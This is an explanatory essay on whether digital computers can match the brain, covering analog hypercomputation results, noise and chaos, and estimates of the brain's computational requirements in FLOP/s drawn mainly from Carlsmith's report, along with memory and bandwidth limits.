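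In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that some neural networks could in theory solve problems that no Turing machine can, provided their weights can be any real number. When the weights are limited to ratios of whole numbers, these networks have exactly the power of a Turing machine.

The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a real number. For example, a weight's first binary digit could be 1 if the first computer program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. Its second digit could give the answer for the second program, and so on. The network can move through the digits one at a time until it reaches the answer for a given program, but it doesn't compute that answer. Something would have had to put all the answers into the weight beforehand.

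A synapse with 4.7 bits of precision could hold the answers for four programs. Tee and Taylor also point out that storing even one real number exactly would take infinite space. Bournez and Campagnolo survey other continuous systems that in theory exceed the power of a Turing machine, and conclude that these results rely on an infinite amount of some resource, such as time, space, precision or energy.

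In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that noise limits a large class of analog systems that work in time steps to what a finite automaton can do. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It can check whether a message contains an even number of 1s, because that takes only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", but it can't check whether messages of any length contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s, because the difference it must track can grow without limit.

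Maass and Sontag showed a year later that common kinds of noise, including noise that follows a bell curve, limit the system even more, so that its answer can depend only on a fixed number of the most recent inputs. It could tell whether a message ends in 101, but not whether the whole message contains an even number of 1s. At each step the noise could move the system to almost any state, so the effects of earlier inputs fade. If each step removes 1 percent of the remaining difference between two histories, less than 1 percent of the original difference is left after 500 steps.

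These theorems count against the idea that continuity gives the brain powers beyond a computer's, but they don't show that brains are weak. A laptop is also a finite automaton, because its memory is finite, though it has an enormous number of states. The theorems also concern what a system can do with messages of unlimited length, which no person ever receives.

They are limited in other ways too. They apply mainly to systems that run in time steps and keep their values within a fixed range, and Bournez and Campagnolo say that researchers don't agree on what a realistic model of noise is. The two also describe differential equations that can simulate a Turing machine despite small disturbances, provided that the values can grow without limit. But those equations are only as powerful as a Turing machine, and a neuron's voltage stays within a range of about 110 millivolts.

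Continuity doesn't help the differential analyzer either. Shannon's idealized version of the machine has no noise. Bournez and Campagnolo report a proof that this version can compute exactly the same functions of real numbers as a digital computer, if it is allowed to approach an answer more and more closely.

### Chaos and equations without computable solutions

Turing anticipated a common objection based on chaos when he remarked that a small error may make a large difference. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If the brain is chaotic, a simulation's rounding errors will grow until the simulation behaves differently from the brain.

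Suppose differences double every 10 milliseconds. A rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶ would become as large as the signal after about 53 doublings, or roughly half a second. Storing twice as many digits would only delay this by another half second.

The brain's own noise has the same effect sooner. A disturbance of one part in 1,000 needs only 10 doublings, which take a tenth of a second. Different random noise would therefore make a perfect copy of a brain diverge from the original faster than rounding errors would make a simulation diverge. The original would be no less intelligent if its noise had been different, so a simulation doesn't need to follow one particular path. Weather models similarly can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can produce realistic weather.

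Chaos would matter for predicting exactly what a particular person will do. It also makes a simulation harder to check, since researchers would have to compare how often the simulation and the brain do various things. They would need this comparison because rounding can bias results as well as scatter them.

Discrete systems can be unpredictable too. Turing wrote a small program that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict new ones. And a network of neurons need not be chaotic. In some models of spiking neurons, the effect of each input fades quickly, and Bournez and Campagnolo note that this prevents chaos.

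In 1979 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards constructed a differential equation whose terms a computer can calculate to any accuracy, though it cannot do the same for any of the equation's solutions. In 1981 they found a similar result for the wave equation, which describes how sound and ripples spread, when the wave starts from a specially designed shape. If some process in the brain followed such an equation, no computer could calculate what that process would do.

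Both examples depend on unusual conditions. In the 1979 equation, the starting state allows more than one solution. Bournez and Campagnolo cite a 1983 result by Ker-I Ko that if an equation meets a mild condition on how sharply the rate of change can vary, the starting state determines one solution, and a computer can calculate it to any accuracy. The wave example needs a starting shape with infinitely fine detail, which noise would blur. That detail encodes answers that no program can compute, much as the digits of a real-valued weight do in a network.

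The standard equations for a neuron's voltage, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, are smooth combinations of sums, products and exponentials. Bournez and Campagnolo report a proof that, for equations this smooth, the time needed to calculate a solution grows only moderately with the number of digits required. The proof doesn't cover every process in the brain, but it shows that a system can change continuously without being hard to compute.

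### What a digital match would cost

A computer might be able to match a continuous process in principle but need an impractical number of steps. Bournez and Campagnolo explain that standard methods for solving differential equations advance in small time steps. To guarantee that the result stays close to the exact solution, the number of steps may have to grow exponentially with the length of time simulated. Warren Smith showed in 2006 that more elaborate methods avoid this exponential growth for some equations, but nobody has shown that this is possible for all of them. So some continuous systems might quickly do things that would take a digital computer far too long. This is less of a concern for brains, because their noise makes it pointless to track one exact solution.

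*Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) compares the energy and equipment that analog and digital electronics need for computation, and applies the comparison to the brain. Which kind uses fewer resources depends on the precision required. An analog circuit can add two electric currents by joining two wires, while a digital circuit needs many transistors to add the corresponding binary numbers, so at low precision the analog circuit uses fewer resources. But each additional bit of precision requires about four times the ratio of signal power to noise power in the analog circuit and only one more stage in the digital adder, so beyond some level of precision the digital circuit uses fewer.

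Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient design mixes analog and digital and spreads information over many wires. By Shannon's formula, one wire that carries 8 bits per sample needs a signal-to-noise power ratio of 65,535, while two wires that carry 4 bits each need a ratio of only 255 each, or 510 in total, less than a hundredth as much. Each wire also adds overhead, so adding more eventually stops helping. Sarpeshkar thought that the brain probably uses such a mixture, and that this is an important reason it needs only 12 watts.

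A dendrite sums thousands of inputs through the physics of its membrane. A digital computer can compute the same sum, but it has to carry out thousands of additions and may use far more energy than the brain. Continuity is therefore only a weak reason to think a digital machine can't match the brain, though it is a good reason to expect the machine to use more energy.

Some people think a digital machine can't match a brain, at least when it comes to consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* lists several objections, including that consciousness requires an ability no computer program can have, that a computer can't even approximate the way a conscious system interacts with its surroundings, and that consciousness requires analog processing. However, someone could believe that only analog systems are conscious and still expect a digital machine to match everything a person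 does.

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no computer program could establish, so the brain must use some physical process that computers can't simulate. If he is right, no amount of digital computation would match that ability. But smoothly varying voltages wouldn't provide such a process, and Penrose looks for it in quantum physics instead.

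## Estimates of the brain's operations per second

Carlsmith sets aside objections like Penrose's and assumes that a powerful enough computer could perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of his longer report, describes four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough. One can add up the computation needed to model the brain's signals, scale up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, use the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, or compare how quickly brains and computers move information. He gives most weight to the first method, which he calls the mechanistic method.

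A number of operations per second that is enough to match the brain's abilities may be far more than necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough for a similar bridge, but a better design might use fewer.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Each time a spike reaches a synapse, a simulation has to work out its effect on the receiving neuron. The cost is therefore

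FLOP/s for synapses = synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total. For the average firing rate, Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain the average of 100 that many older estimates used, though some neurons can fire faster than that. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. His estimate for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was 0.16. Recordings from single neurons often show higher rates, perhaps because the usual methods tend to pick out the most active cells.

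The low estimate is 1 FLOP per spike. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's membrane potential by the synaptic weight, which takes one addition. The model needs no multiplication because a spike either arrives or doesn't.

The high value is 100 FLOP. After a real spike, channels in the receiving cell open and close over several milliseconds, and in 2010 Sarpeshkar estimated that calculating this response takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith raises the figure to 100 to allow for other complications, such as the random release of neurotransmitter.

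| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Spikes reaching synapses per second | 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for synapses | 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

The low and high columns come from Carlsmith, and the middle column uses values about halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The high total is 10,000 times the low one. The number of synapses and the firing rate each account for a factor of 10, and better measurements could narrow both ranges. The FLOP per spike accounts for the remaining factor of 100. No instrument can measure the FLOP per spike directly, because it depends on how much detail a model needs.

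This method counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With steps of 1 millisecond, they would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, so even at 1 FLOP per update they would reach or exceed the top of the range. Carlsmith expects that a simulation can skip idle synapses as long as their weights aren't changing.

### The choice of neuron model

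A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. This may add significantly to the computation even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of thousands, because a synapse receives at most about one spike per second on average in this estimate, while a neuron model usually updates the membrane potential 1,000 times a second or more.

In 2004 Eugene Izhikevich compared how much computation several neuron models require. An integrate-and-fire model, which adds up the inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold, takes about 5 FLOP per simulated millisecond in its simplest form. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the flow of ions through different kinds of channels, take 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or 1,200 per millisecond. Izhikevich's own model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond.

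10¹¹ integrate-and-fire neurons require 5 × 1,000 × 10¹¹, or 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The last column of the table adds the middle estimate for synapses, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, to each result.

| Neuron model | FLOP per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for all neurons | FLOP/s including synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

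For the same brain, the model that needs the most computation gives a total about 80 times as high as the one that needs the least. Synapses account for two thirds of the total in the first row and less than 1 percent in the last.

The choice therefore depends on how much of a neuron's behavior matters. Izhikevich objected that integrate-and-fire models can't reproduce some common behaviors, such as firing that slows down while the input stays the same. His own model can, and he argued that it is mathematically equivalent to a class of Hodgkin-Huxley models. Carlsmith reviews a test on real neurons in which an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6 percent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the most common type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, and 81.6 percent of the spikes of another type of cell. Even a perfect model would miss some spikes, because a real neuron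 doesn't respond identically each time to the same input. However, many such tests inject current into the cell body, so they reveal little about how the dendrites process normal inputs.

Carlsmith concludes that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is probably more than the brain's tasks require. He uses 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for firing decisions, the same range as for synapses. The bottom of this range corresponds to one simple operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds.

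The estimate depends as much on how often the simulation runs the neuron model as on which model it uses. Sarpeshkar (2010) appears to count 1,200 FLOP for each spike a neuron fires, rather than for each millisecond. If each neuron fires once per second, this reduces the Hodgkin-Huxley estimate from 1.2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Learning requires additional computation. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it connects take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse for learning, but calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

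He expects the brain's other signals to add little, because most are slower, less precisely targeted or rarer than spikes. For instance, a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptide, a type of signaling molecule. He therefore keeps his total for synapses, firing decisions and learning at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Dendrites and a network that imitates one neuron

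The models in the table treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Dendrites can combine inputs before they reach the cell body, and can produce spikes of their own. Carlsmith considers a neuron with 1,000 inputs. As a single point, it needs 1,000 additions and a final nonlinear step, such as a threshold. He counts that step as 10 FLOP, so the total is 1,010. If the inputs instead go to 10 branches, each with its own nonlinear step, the branches need 10 × (100 + 10) FLOP. The cell body needs another 20 to add the 10 results and apply its own nonlinear step, for a total of 1,120, which is 11 percent more than for the single point. Because a neuron can't have more branches than inputs, dendrites could increase the total by at most a factor of about 11.

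This result holds only if the simulation already processes every input at every time step. The method that counts only spikes requires less computation. Under that method, a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive an average of one spike per second gets about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. If 100 branches each had to recalculate a 10-FLOP step every millisecond, the neuron would require about 1,000 times as much computation.

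A 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London suggests a much higher number of operations. They fed random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes and membrane potential to the millisecond. According to Carlsmith, who used the 2020 preprint, they needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

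Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose channels respond to the membrane's voltage as well as to neurotransmitter. When the researchers removed the effect of these receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per simulated millisecond. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, about 17,000 times what the Hodgkin-Huxley model requires, and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons.

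This doesn't settle how much computation the neuron's function requires. The study imitated a computer model, not recordings from a living cell, and it aimed to reproduce every spike and the voltage in between. A brain might work just as well if each neuron's output were only roughly right. The study describes the network's size as an upper bound, because a smaller network might do the same job. The amount of computation also depends heavily on the method, even when the output is nearly the same. In an early version of the study, the network ran about 2,000 times as fast as the cell model it imitated.

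A cell's complexity also doesn't show that it does complex work. A hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though predicting it may take one. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this by trying to teach a real pyramidal cell a task that their network could learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a high estimate. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that a single neuron could do it.

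### Scaling up from the retina and visual cortex

The functional method avoids most of these choices about detail. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how much computation the computer needs, and scales that figure up to the whole brain.

Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, which he thought would take about 10⁹ calculations per second. His figure for the whole brain was 10¹⁴, about 100,000 times as much.

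Both steps are uncertain. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Carlsmith estimates that artificial networks that predict the retina's output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, although nobody has shown that the task requires networks so large. The multiplier ranges from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The resulting estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second using Moravec's figure for the retina, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s using the figure for the networks.

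Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2005 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The simulation used 10⁸ calculations per second for 10⁴ neurons, or 10⁴ per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

Carlsmith bases his estimate for the visual cortex on EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into categories using about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognize roughly ten images a second, so the program would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed. He must also guess how much more computation it would need to match human accuracy, and what share of the visual cortex does this kind of work.

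Carlsmith's middle guesses are a factor of 100 and a share of 1 percent of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so this share is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. If that fraction corresponds to 10¹² FLOP/s, the whole brain corresponds to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. More extreme guesses give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up", so the overlap with the mechanistic range only weakly supports that range.

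### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method starts from physics. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, says that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

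An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it performs a FLOP. If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this to about 10²¹ for 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ for circuits that multiply the way current ones do.

Anders Sandberg used the same principle in 2016 but got a ceiling of 1.6 × 10²² operations per second. He took the minimum energy per bit to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half of what the formula gives at body temperature.

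These ceilings apply to a computer that runs on 20 watts. They don't strictly limit the FLOP/s a larger machine would need to match the brain, because the brain might not use operations like FLOP. In theory, a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits, and an ordinary computer might need many FLOP to reproduce them.

Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed these ceilings, partly because the brain seems to be far from the physical limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy. Dividing 7 × 10²¹ by those factors gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. This is close to the mechanistic range, although bits and FLOPs are not equivalent.

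The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts used traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can search a network of points joined by links (edges). It counted each spike at a synapse as one traversed edge and estimated that the brain traverses 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ edges per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every edge traversed per second. At the same ratio, the brain would correspond to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

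But that ratio reflects how engineers chose to build supercomputers, and a brain's ratio could be very different. Christiano made a rougher comparison with the V100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thought the brain's capacity to move information was similar to the chip's or lower, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less for the brain. Carlsmith did not check either estimate in detail.

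### Why the published figures differ

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and he notes that he is not a neuroscientist and that experts disagree. The people he interviewed may also have leaned toward lower figures.

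By his central estimate, a single H100 has enough raw speed to match the brain, at least at its peak rate. The estimate covers only running a finished system, not training one, which might not be possible with available methods.

The table compares this estimate with others that Carlsmith reviews. The units differ, since Moravec and Kurzweil counted "calculations" and not FLOP.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Main assumption |
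|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | The brain needs about 100,000 times what edge and motion detection in the retina needs |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | Fairly simple models of neurons and synapses are enough |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Every synapse performs 200 calculations per second |
| Kurzweil (2005), upper bound | 10¹⁹ | Each event at a synapse takes 1,000 calculations |
| Dettmers (2015) | 10²¹ | Dendrites do much of the computing |
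| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ | Depends on the level of detail |

Kurzweil's 1999 figure assumes 10¹⁴ connections, each performing 200 calculations per second. His 2005 estimate derives a similar rate from the 5 milliseconds a connection takes to reset, so the rate is a maximum rather than an average. With Carlsmith's upper figure of one spike per second, the 1999 calculation would give 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The 2005 upper bound, which is for a simulation that preserves someone's personality, allows 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions between inputs in the dendrites.

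Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, compared each neuron to a convolutional network, a type often used to recognize images, and set the networks' sizes from rough counts of dendrites, synapses and time steps. These choices explain most of the gap between his figure and Carlsmith's. His result is close to the 2 × 10²¹ implied by the single-neuron study, but he didn't test whether a smaller network would be enough.

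Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to emulate a brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a *whole brain emulation* has to produce the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Matching the brain's abilities is not enough. A program trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions.

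The estimates rise steeply with the level of detail simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is for a model of populations of neurons. A network of spiking neurons requires 10¹⁸, a model of the cell's metabolism 10²⁵, and a model of its protein complexes 10²⁷. Simulating the random behavior of single molecules would require 10⁴³. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, most participants seemed to think that the necessary level lay between spiking neurons and metabolism. That range covers a factor of ten million, and the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

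Carlsmith also noticed an inconsistency in Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons. Elsewhere, they multiply the number of components by the FLOP per component and the number of time steps per second. The same calculation for spiking neurons gives 10¹⁵ × 10 × 1,000, or 10¹⁹, which is ten times their figure.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates mostly fall within Carlsmith's range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper about how much computation a civilization could perform, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for one brain. It gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and says the question has "no canonical answer". It treats 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit and doesn't claim that a computer that fast would reproduce a human mind.

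Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, reaches a lower figure from newer inputs. With an average of 0.7 spikes per second and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the brain performs 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. At 20 watts, this is 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey he used fell below the low end of this range. He counts each spike at a synapse as one multiplication but calls the comparison "reductive". Both papers multiply or adopt existing figures, so their agreement with Carlsmith isn't independent evidence about how much detail a model needs.

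Memory may be a harder requirement to meet than speed. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues estimated, and gets 59 to 590 terabytes for the brain's long-term storage. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, so it would take about 740 of them to hold even the lower amount. When Izhikevich simulated a brain, he couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step.

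Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that memory and the speed of connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power. They expect that simulating all 86 billion human neurons in detail and in real time would take an exascale computer, one that performs at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. Researchers have already simulated nearly that many neurons, but in simplified form.

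Researchers don't yet know which biological details a faithful model needs, according to the report. The report proposes finding out by collecting complete data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, current models reproduce only specific behaviors.

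## Whether an operation count measures anything in the brain

Most of these estimates depend on how many FLOP a researcher's chosen model assigns to each spike. Critics therefore say that such an estimate describes the model, and that the brain itself has no number of operations per second.

### What a FLOP/s figure describes

A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can perform up to 10¹⁵ additions or multiplications per second on any numbers that fit its format, and it returns each result as exactly as the format allows. The rate describes the chip as a whole, and a user can check it by supplying numbers and timing the results.

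An experimenter can't give a synapse two arbitrary numbers and read off their product, as one can with a chip. A synapse's response varies from one spike to the next, and often there is none. So the figure of 10¹⁵ spikes per second at synapses counts events in the brain's parts, not how much arithmetic the whole brain could do for someone. By the standard we apply to chips, a person who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers performs 0.1 FLOP/s.

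Quoting a chip's rate also assumes that someone can decide what the chip calculates. According to The Transmitter's *The Brain, in Theory, an excerpt*, a system is programmable if a user can give it instructions to make it behave a certain way. Even a disorganized pile of transistors "can" compute anything computable, in the sense that someone could wire it to do so. What a system's parts could do if rearranged is therefore a poor guide to what the system does. The closest thing to programming in a brain is change in its own cells, which no outside user can set at will.

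The number of operations needed to simulate a system also doesn't show how many the system itself performs. Even if a computer needs at least 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to track the molecules of gas in a jar, the gas isn't doing arithmetic. The comparison with the brain is imperfect, because a neuron that adds up its inputs helps determine what an animal does next, and the addition resembles a step in an artificial neural network. But nobody has shown that thinking requires every one of those additions.

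Operations are even harder to count at smaller scales. Slate's *How Much Can Your Brain Actually Process?* (2016) asks how many "operations" occur when one molecule bumps into another. Moving an atom in a neuron might change the strength of a synapse, while moving one in a transistor doesn't affect the computation, because the circuit still treats the voltage as a 0 or a 1. Terrence Sejnowski, who heads the Salk Institute's Computational Neurobiology Laboratory, told Slate that the brain is much more complex at the biochemical level than neural network models suggest, and that "we don't know enough about the brain" to interpret the relevant measurement at that level.

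Sejnowski's remark is about the limits of current knowledge and doesn't imply that nothing in the brain can be measured. He coauthored the study in which Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse's size stores 4.7 bits. The other experts in the article also tended to think one could in theory measure the brain in bits or operations, though they didn't trust the existing figures. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung called such comparisons "sort of meaningless" but said people can't avoid attempting them.

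Carlsmith cites a 2018 video in which the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimates that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, 400 trillion times Carlsmith's own central estimate. The two figures would contradict each other if both measured the brain's speed, but not if each measures the computing power needed to do a particular task on a computer.

### What would be enough for a computer

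Carlsmith's estimates largely avoid the objection because they concern how many operations a computer would need to do the brain's cognitive tasks. By a task he means producing the right outputs for given inputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code to solve it, all within an hour, and taking at most a week to review a *Nature* submission as well as an average reviewer would. The estimates don't have to cover a single machine that combines every person's best abilities.

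Carlsmith's comparison with an old bridge also applies here. If the old bridge is made of steel, an engineer can still work out how many bricks would be enough to build a new one that does the same job, even though the old one contains no bricks. Similarly, a computer might need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to do a brain's work even though the brain performs no FLOP.

Slate objects that a digital simulation of a V8 engine won't move a car. Moving a car takes physical force, whereas a review of a paper consists of information, which a computer can produce. The objection is stronger when applied to consciousness, which some people think depends on what a brain is made of. For this reason, Carlsmith's definition of a task leaves out consciousness insofar as consciousness involves more than inputs and outputs.

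On this approach, a collision between molecules adds to the estimate only if a computer has to represent it to get the outputs right. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to think many such details don't matter. His example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs, a small group of neurons that generates rhythms. Gene activity in the equivalent neurons differs a lot from crab to crab, yet the networks function the same way, and Hodgkin-Huxley-type models reproduce their rhythms well. He thinks the molecular machinery mainly makes the circuit robust. If so, a computer could reproduce the rhythm without simulating that machinery.

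Marblestone suggests that the whole brain might be like this, but a crab's rhythm is a much simpler output than a scientific review. He would find it very strange if a single spike at a synapse required thousands of FLOP. But he thinks better instruments might reveal more complicated logic at the synapse, and he takes seriously the chance that his estimates rest on a basic mistake.

Noise makes some detail irrelevant, but researchers can't always tell what is noise. Alexander Dimitrov, a computational neuroscientist, told Slate that some or most of the apparent noise may be signal that nobody has explained yet. Carlsmith found that some experts respond to this uncertainty by starting from a simple model that has had some success and asking for evidence that it needs more detail. Others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a simplification keeps everything important.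 The available evidence rarely satisfies either group, so two well-informed people can give very different figures without disagreeing about any experimental result.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Carlsmith says his figure is not "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain", because that phrase could mean several things, which he sorts into four groups.

The simplest definition is the smallest number of FLOP/s that could do the brain's tasks by any method. Studying the brain can't establish this minimum. It also depends on the computer's memory size. A computer with an impossibly large memory could look up a stored answer to every possible input and do almost no arithmetic.

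Some evidence suggests that the brain uses more machinery than a computer would need. Carlsmith cites research by Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Some of this redundancy may exist because single neurons are unreliable, and a digital computer wouldn't need it. However, Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he expects that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain is a better guide to the minimum computation needed than this redundancy suggests, but Carlsmith didn't investigate the claim.

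One could instead require the computer to do the tasks the way the brain does. The number of operations then depends on how closely the computer must imitate the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for different levels of detail span 28 orders of magnitude, and the word "equivalent" doesn't specify which level to use. A requirement loose enough to avoid an arbitrary choice of level may amount to the first meaning again.

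A forecaster might care most about systems that people could create. The smallest program that can do everything a person does may be impossible to find by any realistic training process, while one a thousand times larger might be easy to train. An operation count based on what people could create depends on the available data and training methods, so it could change from year to year without any change in the brain.

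The last group of meanings treats the brain as a computer of unknown design and tries to give it a rate like a chip's. Carlsmith uses the V100 chip to show how badly this can go wrong. The V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of about 10¹⁴. Engineers know which figure to use because they designed the chip to do arithmetic. Carlsmith thinks that such analogies for the brain either reduce to one of the first two meanings or raise new questions.

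Estimates that scale up from one part of the brain have a similar weakness, because they assume that a program does a definite fraction of the brain's work. Carlsmith compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that any fraction is correct, even one as small as a millionth, which someone might offer as a safe lower limit.

### Memory, bandwidth, precision and architecture

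A FLOP count leaves out a lot, even for an ordinary computer. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, but real machines often don't.

Suppose a simulated brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives one spike per second, and each spike requires one addition. Suppose also that each synaptic weight takes one byte of memory. The table compares what the synapses alone would need with what one H100 provides.

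| Resource | Needed for the synapses | Provided by one H100 | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.1 |
| Reading the weights from memory | 10¹⁴ bytes per second | about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second | 30 |
| Storing the weights | 10¹⁴ bytes | 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes | 1,250 |

A tenth of a chip could do the arithmetic, but storing the weights would take 1,250 chips. Those chips would also have to send spikes to one another, which the table doesn't include. The storage requirement is uncertain too. According to Slate, published estimates of the brain's long-term memory range from 100 megabytes to 10 exabytes, a factor of 100 billion.

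*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015) points out that the speed of communication can limit a large computer, however many operations it can perform. AI Impacts therefore also compared brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS). Its *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the brain ahead of the supercomputers of the time by less than a factor of ten. In operations per second, the fastest supercomputer was probably ahead of the brain. Tianhe-2, the fastest in 2015, performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 34 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The two measures would therefore give a forecaster different dates for when computers equal the brain.

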